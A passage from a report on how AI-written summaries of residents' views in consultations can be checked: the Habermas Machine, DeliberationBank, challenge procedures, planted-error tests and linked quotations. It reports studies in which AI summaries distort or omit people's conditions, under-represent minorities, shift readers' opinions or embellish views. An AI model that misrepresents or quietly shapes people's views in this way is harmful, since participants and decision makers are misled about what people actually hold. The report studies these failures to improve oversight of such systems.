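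But the method measures only how far a text leans towards one side. It would give nearly the same score to "close the street if the bus stop stays" and "close the street, and we hope the bus stop stays". It is a rough measure even of overall stance, since the scores of participants' written opinions explained only 41% of the variation in their ratings of the issue. And an average of 0.36 could include groups in which the minority had hardly any influence. Outsiders who compared the machine's statements with those of human mediators found no reliable difference in whether they included the minority view.

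Participants' own opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The side that began as the majority gained members in 29–32% of rounds, and the minority gained members in 20–26%. Someone who started in the minority might therefore approve the final statement because it had moved closer to her view, or because her view had moved closer to the majority's.

### DeliberationBank

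Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, studied summaries of much larger groups. For a dataset they call DeliberationBank, they had 3,000 Americans write opinions on ten questions about technology, social media and public policy, with 300 people for each question. Five language models wrote 750 summaries of batches of these opinions. Another 4,500 people, six for each summary, then wrote their own opinion on the question and rated the summary from 1 to 5 on four points:

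- representativeness, or how well it captured their own opinion
- informativeness
- neutrality
- policy approval, or how suitable it seemed as a basis for decisions.

The raters had not contributed to the summaries they judged, so their ratings measure how well a summary fits people with opinions on the subject, but not whether it was faithful to the people it summarised. A rater might find her view missing because nobody in that batch had expressed it.

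Zhu and colleagues also asked general-purpose language models to rate the summaries from the point of view of each human rater. The models' ratings matched the human ones poorly. The correlation never exceeded 0.4, where 1 would be a perfect match, and for representativeness the better models reached only 0.30–0.35. A small model they trained on the human ratings did better, averaging about 0.48 across the four points, but that is still only a moderate match. No model could predict these ratings perfectly, because each one was a single person's judgement. An operator who replaces participants with an AI judge therefore gets only a rough guess at what they would have said.

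Zhu and colleagues used this trained judge to compare 18 language models as summarisers. The models' average scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Summary quality improved as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off.

To study minorities, the team collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked the writers whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans. On tariffs, the summaries represented people who said yes less well than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on a 0–1 scale. On how AI has changed people's lives, the gap was about 0.02. The 0–1 scale corresponds to eight points on the original rating scale, so a gap of 0.08 is about 0.6 of a point on a question with answers from 1 to 5. The 0.08 gap is also slightly larger than the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models.

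Zhu and colleagues then used a program to pick out opinions that were unusual in content. The summaries also represented these opinions less well, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When they divided people at random, the gap was only 0.001–0.002, so the larger gaps aren't just an effect of comparing small groups with big ones.

The two kinds of minority, people who held rare opinions and people who felt they were in the minority, overlapped by less than 10%. One person wrote that tariffs help restart conversations about race, which hardly anyone else had said, but did not feel part of a minority. Another was unsure about tariffs and wanted more data, as many others did, yet felt out of step with the country. If people often misjudge how common their own opinion is, they are unlikely to know whether a summary gives other people's opinions the right amount of space.

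The gaps come from the trained judge's scores, not from ratings by people in the minority, and the judge may be less accurate for unusual opinions because it saw fewer of them in training. A short summary of 1,000 opinions also can't represent all of them equally well. A low score could mean that the summary reasonably gives a rare opinion half a sentence, or that it leaves out a group the decision would harm.

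### Contesting a group statement

Since the bus users may be the only people who can tell that the paragraph ignores them, several writers argue that participants need a way to challenge it. In Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem*, Beth Simone Noveck argues that AI summaries of public input should preserve disagreement, let readers trace claims back to what people said, and be open to challenge by the people they represent. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes testing AI-backed decisions in general by whether an affected person can see how to challenge one, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and remedy that make sense.

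*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal. Its system would link each clause of a group statement to the contributions behind it. It would check a link by rewriting the clause without that contribution and measuring how much the clause changed. Participants could challenge up to three clauses per round, with a higher limit for people from small groups, and explain each challenge in up to 100 words. The system would offer two or three new wordings, and unresolved disputes would go to a human facilitator. If 20% of active participants objected to a text, the group would have to reconsider it. A random subset of participants would review the final draft before everyone voted on it.

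In Zaghouani's example, 200 people discuss city transport, and 12 of them want better access for disabled people. The draft statement mentions "inclusive design", but one of the 12 objects that it omits wheelchair-accessible vehicles, their main point. She picks one of three new wordings, and the system updates the statement.

This would probably help the resident, since she could challenge the clause that turned her condition into a hope. It would also help with omissions, because the system is meant to flag groups whose views have no close match in the draft. But it looks for matches using the kind of program that compares meaning and can score "keep the bus stop" and "move the bus stop" as similar.

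The 20% threshold gives small groups little power. The 12 people in the example make up 6% of the participants and would need 28 others to force a reconsideration. They can challenge single clauses by themselves, but the other 188 may not like the new wording, and the 12 are again a small minority in the final vote. Zaghouani presents the framework as a plan for experiments, including one that would remove the challenge procedure to see whether it makes a difference. There are no results yet on how many people would use the procedure.

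People who lose may also accept a result for reasons that have little to do with its fairness. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, had 181 Americans vote on three proposals about work, such as a minimum wage of $30 an hour, and then told all of them that each decision had gone against them. Some participants first explored a chart of other people's predicted positions, where they could read and hear those people's experiences. These participants trusted the outcome about 0.7 standard deviations more than those who hadn't seen the chart.

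However, the results were fictitious, and the researchers had selected the people on the chart so that their average position matched the announced decision. This let them study how people react to losing, but it also shows that a persuasive display can raise trust in a result that no real vote produced. A city could use such a display to make its paragraph more acceptable to the bus users without changing the text.

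The chart included a button that let participants correct the system's prediction of their position, though the experiment didn't test the button's effect separately. Among people who had earlier been interviewed by an AI for 45 minutes, the chart raised trust by only about 0.2 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people may have felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. The interview did make participants feel more heard.

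Even when a minority's view gets into the discussion, the group may discount it. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* reports a 2026 experiment with 96 people in South Korea, in groups of three senior members and one junior. An AI rewrote the junior member's private messages and mixed them with its own counterarguments to hide who had written them. The senior members discounted the messages because they seemed to come from a machine, and the junior members felt ignored.

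### Drafting by the group or by a machine

Some practitioners object to machine summaries even when they are accurate. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) report that facilitators of citizens' assemblies have seen participants lose energy when an AI takes over making sense of a discussion. One facilitator called the sorting of ideas into themes "the heart of the process". Zakia Elvang, of We Do Democracy, described the danger as a "layer of plastic wrap" between participants and the encounter. The summary looks transparent, but it separates people from a result that is supposed to be theirs.

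This evidence consists of impressions from facilitators, who have a professional interest in the outcome. But drafting a text together has an advantage whatever the mood of the group. If the resident and her neighbours wrote the paragraph themselves, she would hear why someone wants the vans gone and they would hear about her mother. She could then judge whether the paragraph was fair to the others, at least in a group small enough for everyone to speak.

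The case for machine drafting starts with the problems of human drafting. Confident speakers can dominate a meeting, whoever writes the text can slip in their own opinion, and two hundred residents can't write a paragraph together in an evening. Outsiders in the Habermas Machine study thought the human mediators' statements were more likely than the machine's to express the writer's personal view. In another part of that study, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their groups ended up no closer to agreement. With the machine, the gap between the two sides' shares of the group grew by about eight percentage points, so more people ended up on the same side.

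Chwalisz and colleagues accept some uses of AI drafts. They describe a 40-person assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, that worked in seven languages. When the day ended, each member got an AI summary in their own language, which a facilitator had reviewed, for the group to discuss and revise. Without the summary, some members could hardly have followed what the others had said. But people may leave such a draft mostly as it is. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study seldom edited AI paragraphs about their own opinions, and members of a group may be even less likely to correct sentences about somebody else.

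## Ways to make endorsement more reliable

A city that wants to rely on its residents' endorsements can choose from at least eight remedies. Some help people catch or report errors, and others measure how far their endorsements can be trusted. The table lists the weakness that each remedy addresses and the closest setting in which researchers have tried it.

| Remedy | Weakness it addresses | Closest setting so far | Main cost |
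|---|---|---|---|
| Participants write their view first | The summary may change the view | AI paragraphs about people's own opinions | A few minutes of typing |
| Asking what is wrong or missing before the rating | People may not report errors | Findings written by human researchers | Some needless corrections |
| Participants' own words beside each claim | People may not notice errors | AI summaries of medical notes | More to read, and some wrong links |
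| A choice between the summary and a rival | The rating may not be about fidelity | AI-made profiles of people | A second text to read |
| Rating one's own text | The rating may not be about fidelity | AI interviews | A comparison group |
| A second rating after a delay | The summary may change the view | Falsified survey answers | Dropout |
| Independent readers of the transcript | People may not notice or report errors | AI labels for people's answers | The readers' time |
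| Planted errors | People may not notice or report errors | Swapped answers and chatbot replies | Deception |

None of the eight shows that individual endorsements amount to endorsement by the group. For a group statement, the nearest equivalent is to deliberately leave out one member's view, as Bakker and colleagues did, and see whether that member objects.

### Writing first

Before the chatbot asks anything, the resident could type a few sentences on whether she wants the street closed, on what condition, and why. The system would save this text and prevent later changes. If clean air then appeared in her summary, the city could check whether she had thought of it before she saw any AI wording.

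People who write after seeing an AI's text tend to write something closer to it. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), 47 people wrote with and without an AI suggestion. After seeing a suggestion, they used more of the AI's words and more often matched its positive or negative tone on particular points. Their texts also became more similar to the AI's in overall meaning, but possibly by chance. Most of the effect came from a task in which the AI supplied a complete answer, and a summary also looks like a complete answer to the person reading it.

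*Reactive Writers* (2026), based on 19 interviews and 1,291 writing sessions, suggests why being able to edit an AI's text is no substitute for writing first. Writers often read the AI's suggestions before they had finished working out their own ideas, then built on what they read. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

Having participants write first also gives the model better material. Röttger and colleagues measured how much AI-written paragraphs changed readers' impressions of the writer on 20 scales from 0 to 100. The average change was 10.5 points when the model had only the writer's agreement rating, and 4.8 when it rewrote a full paragraph.

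The drawback is that people may defend a position because they have put it in writing, which is why Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for opinions in advance. First thoughts can also be incomplete. If the resident remembers the bus only when the chatbot asks about transport, a summary that mentions it is accurate and more complete than her saved text. When the summary and her text differ, the city should ask her about the difference.

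### Asking what is wrong or missing

Before asking for a rating, the operator could ask two open questions, "What is wrong in this summary?" and "What is missing from it?" These make objecting an ordinary part of the task, which should help people who see an error but are too polite or tired to raise it.

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) used a more common design. Participants typed an opinion, saw an AI summary of it, and answered "Does this capture your view well enough?" Those who answered "no" got a text box containing the summary, which they could edit or rewrite. This is much better than a rating with no chance to correct the summary, but participants can avoid a writing task by clicking "yes". "Well enough" also suggests that small errors don't matter. The operator could show everyone the text box before asking the question, so that answering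 "yes" no longer saves any work.

There is little evidence that direct questions bring out more objections. For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), twelve participants read a 15-page report and then discussed every finding in an interview. The researchers asked whether each finding reflected their experience, whether anything was inaccurate or overstated, and whether relevant experiences were missing. The answers added explanatory material but didn't change any interpretation. The analysis may have been sound, or the twelve volunteers may have been the participants most sympathetic to it.

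Evidence from clinical notes is more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted notes in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But correcting notes is part of a clinician's job. In simulations it took an average of 4.5 minutes per note, longer than most residents will spend checking a four-sentence summary of their views.

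Asking participants what is wrong with a summary implies that something is wrong, so some will try to be helpful by finding fault with an accurate one. The operator can estimate how often this happens by having independent readers check the objections against the transcripts.

### Showing people their own words

The system can help people notice errors by showing the passage of the conversation that each claim is based on. Beside "hopes public transport will stay accessible", the resident would see her own statement that she would accept the closure if the bus kept its stop there.

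Of these remedies, linking phrases in the summary to their source passages has the best direct evidence. Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024), in *Traceable Text*, gave people medical notes alongside summaries written by GPT-4. In one version, hovering over a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching passage in the note. The other version showed the same texts without links. Some summaries contained errors that GPT-4 had made itself, either contradicting the note or going beyond it, and participants answered questions that required them to spot the conflict.

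Twenty people completed the study. On the summaries with errors, they answered 28 of 40 questions correctly with the links and 5 of 40 without them. With the links, they also took 1.8 minutes per question instead of 2.9. Their confidence was about the same either way, so asking people how sure they are wouldn't have revealed the difference.

These were other people's medical notes, full of unfamiliar terms. The resident knows what she meant, so she might do better without links and gain less from them. But the 5 out of 40 result is a reason to worry about AI mediators, because those readers also had the source text on the screen.

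Links from the summary to the conversation can't reveal an omission, because an omitted point has no claim in the summary to click on. Kambhamettu and colleagues' design partly solves this by letting readers highlight every source passage that has a counterpart in the summary. In the resident's chat log, the sentence about her mother would stay unhighlighted.

The links can also be wrong. Medical experts reviewed 159 of them and found 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 incorrect. Even a correct link can make a distorted claim look well supported. For example, "hopes public transport will stay accessible" is distorted, but it does come from her sentence about the bus.

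A display that people like may not make them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested ways of presenting an AI agent's work for human review. Their new interface, which spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. More material also takes participants longer to review. *Is It Safe To Learn And Share?* (2025) notes that member checks that return large amounts of raw data get low response rates and little feedback. Short quotations are probably better than the whole transcript.

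### A choice between two summaries

As well as asking the participant how accurate her summary is, the operator can show it to her beside a rival summary, unlabelled and in random order, and ask which one describes her view. This guards against participants rating a summary highly because it is vague or pleasant. As in Forer's class, participants in *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions* all received the same vague personality report, and they rated its accuracy at 6.71 on average on a scale from 1 to 9. If they had been asked to choose between their own report and a neighbour's, they could only have guessed, because the texts were identical.

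The choice of rival largely determines what the test can show. In *AI and My Values* (2026), 20 people compared AI answers written as if by them with answers from an "Anti-User". Most found the Anti-User easy to identify, even without labels, though one person rated both answers highly on a question about good and evil. Picking out an obvious opposite shows little about whether a summary is faithful. The resident would reject a summary that opposed the car-free street even if her own summary had left out her condition.

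Participants in that study also paid close attention to style. One recognised "the exact words" and way of speaking, and another found an answer personal because it mentioned national parks and a fear of heights. A good rival summary should therefore match the true one in length, tone and amount of detail. It could be a summary of another resident who also supports the closure, if that person consents and the operator removes identifying details. Or the model could write it from the same conversation with a different emphasis, which makes the test harder.

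People don't always recognise their own profiles. In *Evaluating the capability of large language models to personalize science texts* (2024), 14 of 23 participants picked their true profile over its opposite, which is not significantly better than guessing. But with so few participants, a significant result required 17 correct choices, so the study could easily have missed a real ability to tell the profiles apart.

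A simple correction accounts for guessing. Suppose 80% of residents choose the right summary out of two. If a share r of them recognise it and the rest guess, the share who choose correctly is r + (1 − r)/2, so r is 60%.

Even a perfect score would show only that the summary is better than its rival, since both could omit the bus. *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026) addresses this by collecting both rankings and ratings. Its 20 participants ranked three AI responses to each scenario, one based on an AI-inferred profile of the participant, one on the participant's own questionnaire answers, and one on no personal profile. They also rated how appropriate each response was. An operator could do something similar by offering "neither" as an answer and asking for corrections to the chosen summary.

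### Rating one's own text

The operator can ask a random group of participants to rate the text they typed at the start, using the same scale that everyone else uses to rate the summaries. These ratings provide a benchmark for a good score, since Geiecke and Jaravel found that people don't give full marks even to their own words.

Using people's own text as a baseline doesn't require asking them an additional question. But scoring higher than that baseline doesn't prove that a summary is faithful. In Röttger and colleagues' study, writers often preferred AI paragraphs that made them sound more extreme, so a summary could score higher by embellishing. The baseline is more useful as a warning, because summaries that score well below people's own text probably have something wrong with them.

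### Rating the summary again later

A week after the interview, the operator could ask the resident to state her view again, then show her the summary and ask for a new rating. Seeing the summary first would remind her of its wording. A summary's influence can last a week, so the city should also compare her new statement with the one she wrote before the interview.

What people tell an AI interviewer can be fairly stable. Geiecke and Jaravel cite a study by Chopra and Haaland in which the content of AI interviews about investing predicted choices the same people made in a survey eight months later. This supports the reliability of the interviews, though it doesn't test summaries of them.

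People are worse at catching errors after a delay, as Sagana and colleagues found with witnesses, so the later rating should supplement the immediate check. Some participants also won't return for the later rating, and those who do may be the most satisfied or the most annoyed.

### Readers who compare summary and transcript

Independent readers can check a summary without relying on the participant to notice or report errors. Two people would read the chat log and list the participant's position, conditions and reasons before they saw the summary. They would then mark each item as kept, changed or missing, and mark anything the summary had added. They shouldn't know how the participant rated the summary.

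Participants need to see the transcript as well as the summary, because a reader who sees only a fluent summary may trust it most where it is least accurate. Röttger and colleagues had readers play a game in which they could entrust real money to the writer of a paragraph. Readers entrusted more to people whose paragraphs an AI had written, and the difference was about four times as large for the most distorted paragraphs as for the least distorted ones.

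This remedy takes the most time. In Kambhamettu and colleagues' study, medical experts took 10–25 minutes to check a summary of about 150 words and its links against a 300-word note. At that speed, 200 summaries would take each reader 33–83 hours. Summaries of opinions about a street should be faster to check, and the operator can check a random sample.

AI systems could check summaries for errors before participants do. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they missed were all deletions. Using several systems would therefore help, but human readers should look particularly for what is missing.

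If the readers think the summary gives too much weight to the vans and the resident disagrees, she may know better, because the readers have only what she typed.

### Planting errors

Planting errors in summaries is a direct way to measure whether participants notice and report misstatements. Suppose the city interviews 1,000 residents and has a model write a summary for each. A program picks 200 summaries at random and changes one claim in each, for example by turning a condition into a hope. Someone checks that the new claim conflicts with the transcript and that the sentence still reads naturally, because a clumsy edit would reveal the change. Residents then review their summaries as usual.

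The city has to decide beforehand what counts as catching an error. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said that the reply on the screen wasn't the one they had chosen. Complaints about its quality didn't count. The city could similarly require the resident to identify the altered claim.

Suppose residents catch 80 of the 200 errors, a detection rate of 40%. The standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. Roughly doubling it gives a 95% margin of error of 7 points, so the true rate is probably between 33% and 47%. With only 50 altered summaries, the margin would be 14 points.

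This calculation assumes one altered summary per person. Most of Wu's participants caught none of their four swaps, so those swaps weren't independent tests. Someone who catches one error may also become suspicious of everything that follows.

If the 120 residents who didn't catch the error all endorsed their summaries, the endorsement rate for altered summaries is 60%. Of the 800 residents with unaltered summaries, 720 (90%) endorsed them. The likelihood ratio, which is the endorsement rate for faithful summaries divided by the rate for unfaithful ones, is then about 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5. Given chance variation in both rates, it is probably between 1.3 and 1.7.

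That figure is correct only if every unaltered summary is faithful, and some won't be. Suppose independent readers find that 80 of the 800 are unfaithful, and that residents endorse these at the same rate as the altered ones, giving 48 endorsements. The other 672 endorsements would then come from the 720 faithful summaries, a rate of 93%, and the ratio would rise slightly to about 1.6. An endorsement would raise the chance that an unaltered summary is faithful from 90% to 93%. An objection would be more informative, raising the chance that the summary is unfaithful from 10% to 40%.

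The result also depends on which kinds of error the city plants. Suppose it planted 50 of each kind, and residents caught 35 reversals, 20 additions, 15 shifts of emphasis and 10 omissions, or 40% overall. If half of the model's real errors were shifts of emphasis and half were omissions, residents would catch only 25% of them. They would endorse 75% of the summaries with such errors, and the likelihood ratio would fall to about 1.2. The city can use the independent readers' findings to decide which mix to plant, though the catch rate for each kind of error has a margin of error of 11–14 points.

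Doctors given a similar task, checking AI-drafted replies to their patients, missed on average two thirds of the drafts with errors, according to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that they submitted 35–45% of the drafts with errors unedited, although the errors could harm patients. The resident knows her own view better than a doctor knows every patient's file, so these results don't predict how many errors she would catch. They do suggest that expertise and responsibility don't guarantee a careful check.

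### Telling participants about planted errors

The city must tell participants about the planted errors before they leave and show those with altered summaries the correct text. Otherwise a participant may go home with a false idea of her own opinion, and the city may record her endorsement of a view she doesn't hold. A general notice that some summaries contained errors isn't enough, because she wouldn't know whether hers did or which part to disregard. In Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiments, warning people about an AI's bias after the task didn't undo its influence. The city should mark the altered claim, put the participant's own words beside it, and ask her to check the corrected summary.

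Wu showed participants a full explanation before giving them the code they needed to complete the study, and let them withdraw their data, which nobody did. The city could also use its debriefing to ask residents which claim they think it changed, before revealing the answer. Some correct answers will come from residents who noticed the change and kept quiet, but others will be guesses, so this can't give an exact count of who noticed.

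Some people will resent being deceived with planted errors, and a public consultation depends on trust. A city could run the test in a paid pilot, or tell everyone beforehand that some summaries contain deliberate mistakes. That warning may make people read more carefully, so the measured detection rate would apply only to consultations that give the same warning and keep planting errors.

### Combining the remedies

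Nobody should have to go through all eight checks. A resident who has written a paragraph, answered thirty questions, checked four quotations and compared two summaries will be tired by the time she gives her rating. The operator can avoid this by giving different checks to different random groups.

Some remedies also interfere with each other. A rival summary may introduce the resident to an argument that she repeats a week later, which spoils the delayed rating as a test of influence. Quotations beside each claim make planted errors easier to catch, so a detection rate measured with quotations doesn't apply to a check without them. The delayed rating should include only people who saw neither a rival summary nor a planted error, and the pilot should display summaries exactly as the real consultation will.

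A pilot with 1,000 people who check summaries, and another 100 who rate their own text, could work like this:

1. Everyone writes a few sentences about their view before the AI interview begins.
2. After the interview, the 1,000 see a summary with their own words beside each claim. A random 200 of these summaries contain one planted error. The other 100 people rate the text they wrote at the start.
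3. The 1,000 say what is wrong and what is missing, then answer whether the summary reports their view accurately.
4. A random 100 people with unaltered summaries choose between their own summary and a closely matched rival, with "neither" as an option.
5. Before anyone leaves, the operator explains the planted errors. People who received one see the correct text and check it again.
6. A week later, a random 200 of those who saw neither a planted error nor a rival state their view again, then rate their summary.
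7. Two independent readers compare a random 200 unaltered summaries with the transcripts.

Birt and colleagues ask researchers who use member checking to publish examples of the documents and replies. For AI-written summaries, a study should also report:

- the model and its instructions, the exact question and scale, and whether the developer trained the model or selected drafts using participants' ratings
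- how many people the operator invited, and how many started, reached the check, refused to rate, left partway or didn't reply later, with any known differences between these groups
- the full spread of ratings, including those for people's own text
- how many people edited their summary, what they changed, and which requested changes the system didn't make
- what people objected to and what the operator did about it
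- the number and kinds of planted errors, the rule for counting one as caught, and the detection rate for each kind with its margin of error
- the endorsement rates for altered and unaltered summaries, and the likelihood ratio calculated from them
- how often people chose their own summary over the rival, how close the rival was, and how many chose "neither"
- how many summaries the independent readers found unfaithful, and how often the readers disagreed
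- how people's statements and ratings changed after the delay.
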